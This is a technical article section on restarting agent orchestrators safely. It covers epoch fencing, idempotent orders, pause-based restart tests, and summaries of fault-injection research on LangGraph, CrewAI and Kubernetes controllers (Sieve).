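| Steps | If the replacement swaps them | If it crashes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, seal | It has to guess its number, and two replacements may both seal with 8 | The old run can still write to the repository and the gateway until epoch 9 seals them |
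| Seal, read | The old run can change something the replacement has already read | Nobody can write, because the resources refuse 7 and the holder of 8 is gone |
| Read, list survivors | It does not know whom to ask | Nothing breaks, and epoch 9 repeats both steps |
| List survivors, settle actions | It may ask a person about an order that C's harness has a confirmation for | Nothing breaks, and epoch 9 repeats both steps |
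| Settle actions, decide | It may give C's task to a new subagent, which orders again | Epoch 9 finds the order marked "completed" |
| Decide, dispatch | It may start E on the question that B is about to answer | The task list names D, which never started, so epoch 9 gets no answer and reassigns the task |

A crash of the replacement orchestrator is most disruptive just after sealing. If the old orchestrator was only slow, it and its subagents were still doing useful work, and now every push fails until epoch 9 is ready. Supervising software should therefore start another replacement as soon as it detects the exit.

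The order of steps 4 and 5 matters least, and they could run in parallel if every supplier honored keys. If a supplier doesn't, a confirmation in C's harness log may save a phone call.

Step 4 must not change anything, and this is easy to get wrong. Khan found that an ordinary status query on a paused workflow used up the workflow's one permitted resume, because the repaired software couldn't distinguish a status query from a resume request. The released version lets a caller mark a request as inspection only.

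In step 7 the harness must register each subagent before starting it, as adoption requires. A crash during step 5 is safe if the supplier honors the key, because epoch 9 resends the same stored request.

### Decisions that have to fit together

Step 6 goes through the tasks one at a time, but two decisions that are each fine alone can conflict. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a release workflow as an example. The normal plan gets approval and then deploys. The emergency plan deploys and then files a report. The policy permits both plans, and the workflow has to keep both possible. If the software deploys first, the normal plan can only finish by getting approval afterwards, which the policy forbids. If the software refuses to deploy first, the emergency plan is impossible. No rule keeps both plans available, so the paper's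 checker rejects the combination.

The checker works from a record that the agent cannot change. It lists every way the remaining work could finish within the policy, then removes any that could make a still-required result impossible to reach, repeating this until no more need removing. If none remain, it returns a proof that there is no safe way to continue.

In another of their examples, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier, and the restored workspace has no trace of the approval or the payment. Zheng and colleagues therefore require the record to link every call to the action it refers to, so that the repeated approval request reuses the first approval. They prove that two records with the same calls and authorizations can need opposite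 answers if these links differ. The effect names in the gateway's record, such as `order-parts/1`, provide this link for C's order.

They also prove that a tool call and a change of rules always take effect in one order or the other. If the call comes first, the checker's answer is out of date and the system must compute it again. If the change comes first, the call fails because its authorization token is no longer valid. A similar conflict can arise in step 6 of a restart, because B may finish while the replacement is deciding what to do with it. The transaction that records the decision should confirm that the task hasn't changed since step 3.

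Six modules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, cover the checker and the main rule the running system must maintain. Nineteen tests and measurements on workflows with 2 to 128 possible results exercise the program itself. The guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through the trusted software. For three subagents, a person or a short list of incompatible tasks would probably be enough.

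### Pause the old orchestrator instead of killing it

To reproduce the fault, a restart test has to bring the old orchestrator back. A test that only kills the orchestrator and checks whether the replacement finishes the job will pass even if no resource checks epochs, because a dead orchestrator sends nothing.

On Linux or macOS, a tester can freeze a process with `kill -STOP` and wake it with `kill -CONT`. The test goes as follows:

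1. Start the orchestrator and its subagents on a task with a test repository and a test supplier.
2. Freeze the orchestrator's whole harness. Delaying only the model's answer isn't enough if the harness renews the lease in the background.
3. Wait until the replacement has finished step 7, then wake the old one.
4. Check that nothing the old orchestrator sends changes a resource, that it exits with the status "replaced", and that nothing restarts it.

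Jarmak adds that the refusal should appear in the system's log as a fencing event. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether the check stopped a stale write or the old orchestrator never attempted one. The tester should then repeat the test, freezing A instead of the orchestrator, because A's harness has its own code for handling a refusal.

A test also needs to be run on a version of the system that should fail it. Jarmak recommends running the same faults against a naive recovery program that starts again from the first step. If that program produces no duplicates, the test is flawed. It may be blocking the outside actions, giving the program information it wouldn't have in production, or injecting the fault at the wrong moment. For the pause test, the equivalent is to switch off the repository's epoch check and confirm that the old run's push goes through.

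To test late messages, the tester can put a small proxy between A and the repository and have it hold A's push until D has started. A proxy in front of the supplier can let an order through but hold back the reply until the replacement has resent the order. The supplier's list should then contain only one order.

A fault triggered "about two seconds in" hits whatever the program happens to be doing at that moment, which makes the test unreliable. Jarmak instead puts named stopping points in the code and triggers the fault there. She also cites a study by Vogel and colleagues of three data-processing systems in which the effect of a failure changed as failures were repeated, so a tester should freeze several orchestrators in a row and keep the result of each.

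### Crashes between an action and its record

Jarmak lists five moments at which to kill a worker that is changing something outside the system. Applied to C's order and the gateway, they look like this:

| Kill the gateway | Entry after the crash | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts to send the order | Intended | Send it or cancel it |
| After it starts sending, before the supplier accepts | Sending | Resend with the stored key |
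| After the supplier accepts, before the reply arrives | Sending | Resend with the stored key |
| After the reply arrives, before the gateway records it | Sending | Resend with the stored key |
| After the gateway records the reply | Completed | Return the stored confirmation |

The three middle cases leave the same entry, so the recovery code has to handle them the same way. A test that crashes only at the first and last points would miss every difficult case. The tester should also confirm from the exit status that the kill happened where intended, because a run in which the worker finishes normally doesn't test recovery.

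In her own demonstration, Jarmak killed a worker during a step. The recovered run passed all 13 of her checks and produced the same output as an undisturbed run. She concludes only that the system behaved correctly for that kill under that configuration, which is a fair example of how much one such test establishes.

Khan tested LangGraph more exhaustively. His two-task test workflow saves its progress in five operations, and he killed the process after each one. The workflow recovered every time, but after each of the first four kills it repeated work it had already completed. The fifth kill came after the workflow had finished.

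Khan's tests measure five frameworks against six properties that a resumed workflow should have. The results for LangGraph 1.2.9 were mixed:

| Property | LangGraph 1.2.9 |
|---|---|
| The workflow continues from the last recorded point | Held after a pause for human input |
| Each effect happens at most once | Held after a pause, failed after a crash |
| A new answer at an old decision point starts a branch that uses that answer | Failed, because the first answer was used again |
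| The framework refuses to save invalid state | Failed, without any warning |
| One approval permits one resume | Held for one process at a time, failed for several at once |
| The same record always leads to the same recovery decision | Held |

No two of the five frameworks gave the same pattern of results. After a crash, CrewAI ran a completed step a second time, but its saved counter still showed the correct value, 11, because CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the beginning. Only Khan's separate log of effects contained the duplicate. A test of the orchestrator should therefore count orders at the test supplier, not in the orchestrator's task list.

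A system can also avoid duplicates by never recovering. The framework pydantic-graph repeated nothing after a mid-step crash because it could not load the file it had saved. Every test should therefore require the job to finish. It should also check whether the software rejects an extra process before that process acts. In Khan's first attempted fix, the software rejected the extra process only after it had performed the action.

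Khan also wrote the six properties as a formal model and had a program check every reachable state, about 7.4 million in the largest version. A separate machine-checked proof covers workflows of any size. Both concern the reference design and show that the six properties can hold together, while the findings about the frameworks come from the tests.

### What Sieve found in Kubernetes controllers

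A restarted orchestrator resembles a Kubernetes controller, a program that repeatedly compares the recorded state of a cluster of machines with the desired state and issues corrections. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that tests controllers by interfering with the information they receive about the cluster. Sieve needs only instructions for installing the controller and some ordinary test jobs.

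Sieve first records a run without faults. It then repeats the run many times, each time creating one of three situations:

- It crashes the controller after one of its updates, so that the restarted controller finds the work half done.
- It connects the controller to a server whose data is out of date, so that the controller sees an earlier state again.
- It holds back notifications, so that the controller misses a change that came and went.

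Sieve then compares each run with the undisturbed one, checking both the final state and the changes along the way. In ten popular controllers it found 46 new bugs, of which developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 when the paper appeared. The false-positive rate was 3.5 percent, and testing all the controllers took less than seven hours on 11 machines. Only five of the 46 bugs would have shown up as an exception or a crash, so a test that only looks for error messages would have missed most of them.

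One of the bugs closely resembles the problem of old and new runs. A test job shut down a MongoDB database cluster and created a new one with the same name. Sieve then connected the controller to an out-of-date server that still showed the old cluster as marked for deletion. Because the controller compared the clusters' names and not their unique IDs, it applied the mark to the new cluster and deleted all of that cluster's running programs and storage.

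The same three situations make good tests for an orchestrator. A tester can crash the replacement in each of the six gaps between steps, let it read the task list from a lagging copy, and cancel and reopen a task under the same name while the replacement is restarting. The second test should fail if step 3 reads from a lagging copy, because sealing the main database does not update that copy.

Comparing runs is harder with a language model, which may divide the work differently each time. Sieve leaves out values that vary from run to run, but an agent's whole plan can vary. A restart test can avoid this by using scripted steps like Khan's or by replaying recorded model answers. This misses few of the faults being tested for, since most are in the harness and the resources. A few runs with a live model are still worth doing to see how it behaves after a resource refuses its request.

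Since Sieve, Sun and his colleagues have formally verified Kubernetes controllers whose performance is close to that of ordinary ones (Sun, 2025). He still considers testing necessary for the many controllers without proofs, and for bugs that arise where verified and unverified software meet.

### When less will do

Many teams that run agents don't need a procedure this elaborate. Before adopting software that manages long-running work, Jarmak asks whether valuable work would be lost or left exposed if the process died partway, whether the job waits for outside events, and whether it does anything irreversible. If all three answers are no, she uses a timer and a lock file, and rereads the source data on each run. One of her maintenance jobs takes about 44 seconds and runs every two hours. Its guard against overlapping runs never triggered in 77 runs.

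Three situations in particular don't need epochs.

If the subagents run inside the orchestrator's process, or in a container that ends with it, none are left running when a replacement starts after a crash, provided the old process has definitely exited by then. Missed heartbeats alone do not prove that it has. C's order would still need its key.

When a task only reads, two subagents doing the same research waste money but damage nothing. A random ID on each request is enough for these tasks, because the harness only has to match each answer to its request.

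Searching files or compiling code again only takes time, whereas a repeated push, ticket or deployment changes what other people see. If an unnecessary search or compile costs $3 of model use and happens twice a month, a gateway that takes a week to build will never pay for itself. A gateway also isn't worth building for subagents that each write to a private branch, as long as a person reads every branch before merging it.

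These conditions can stop holding without anyone intending it. A read-only research agent, for example, becomes a writer when somebody gives it a tool for posting to the team's issue tracker. That is a good time to run the pause test, because otherwise the team may not notice the change until a stale worker posts something.
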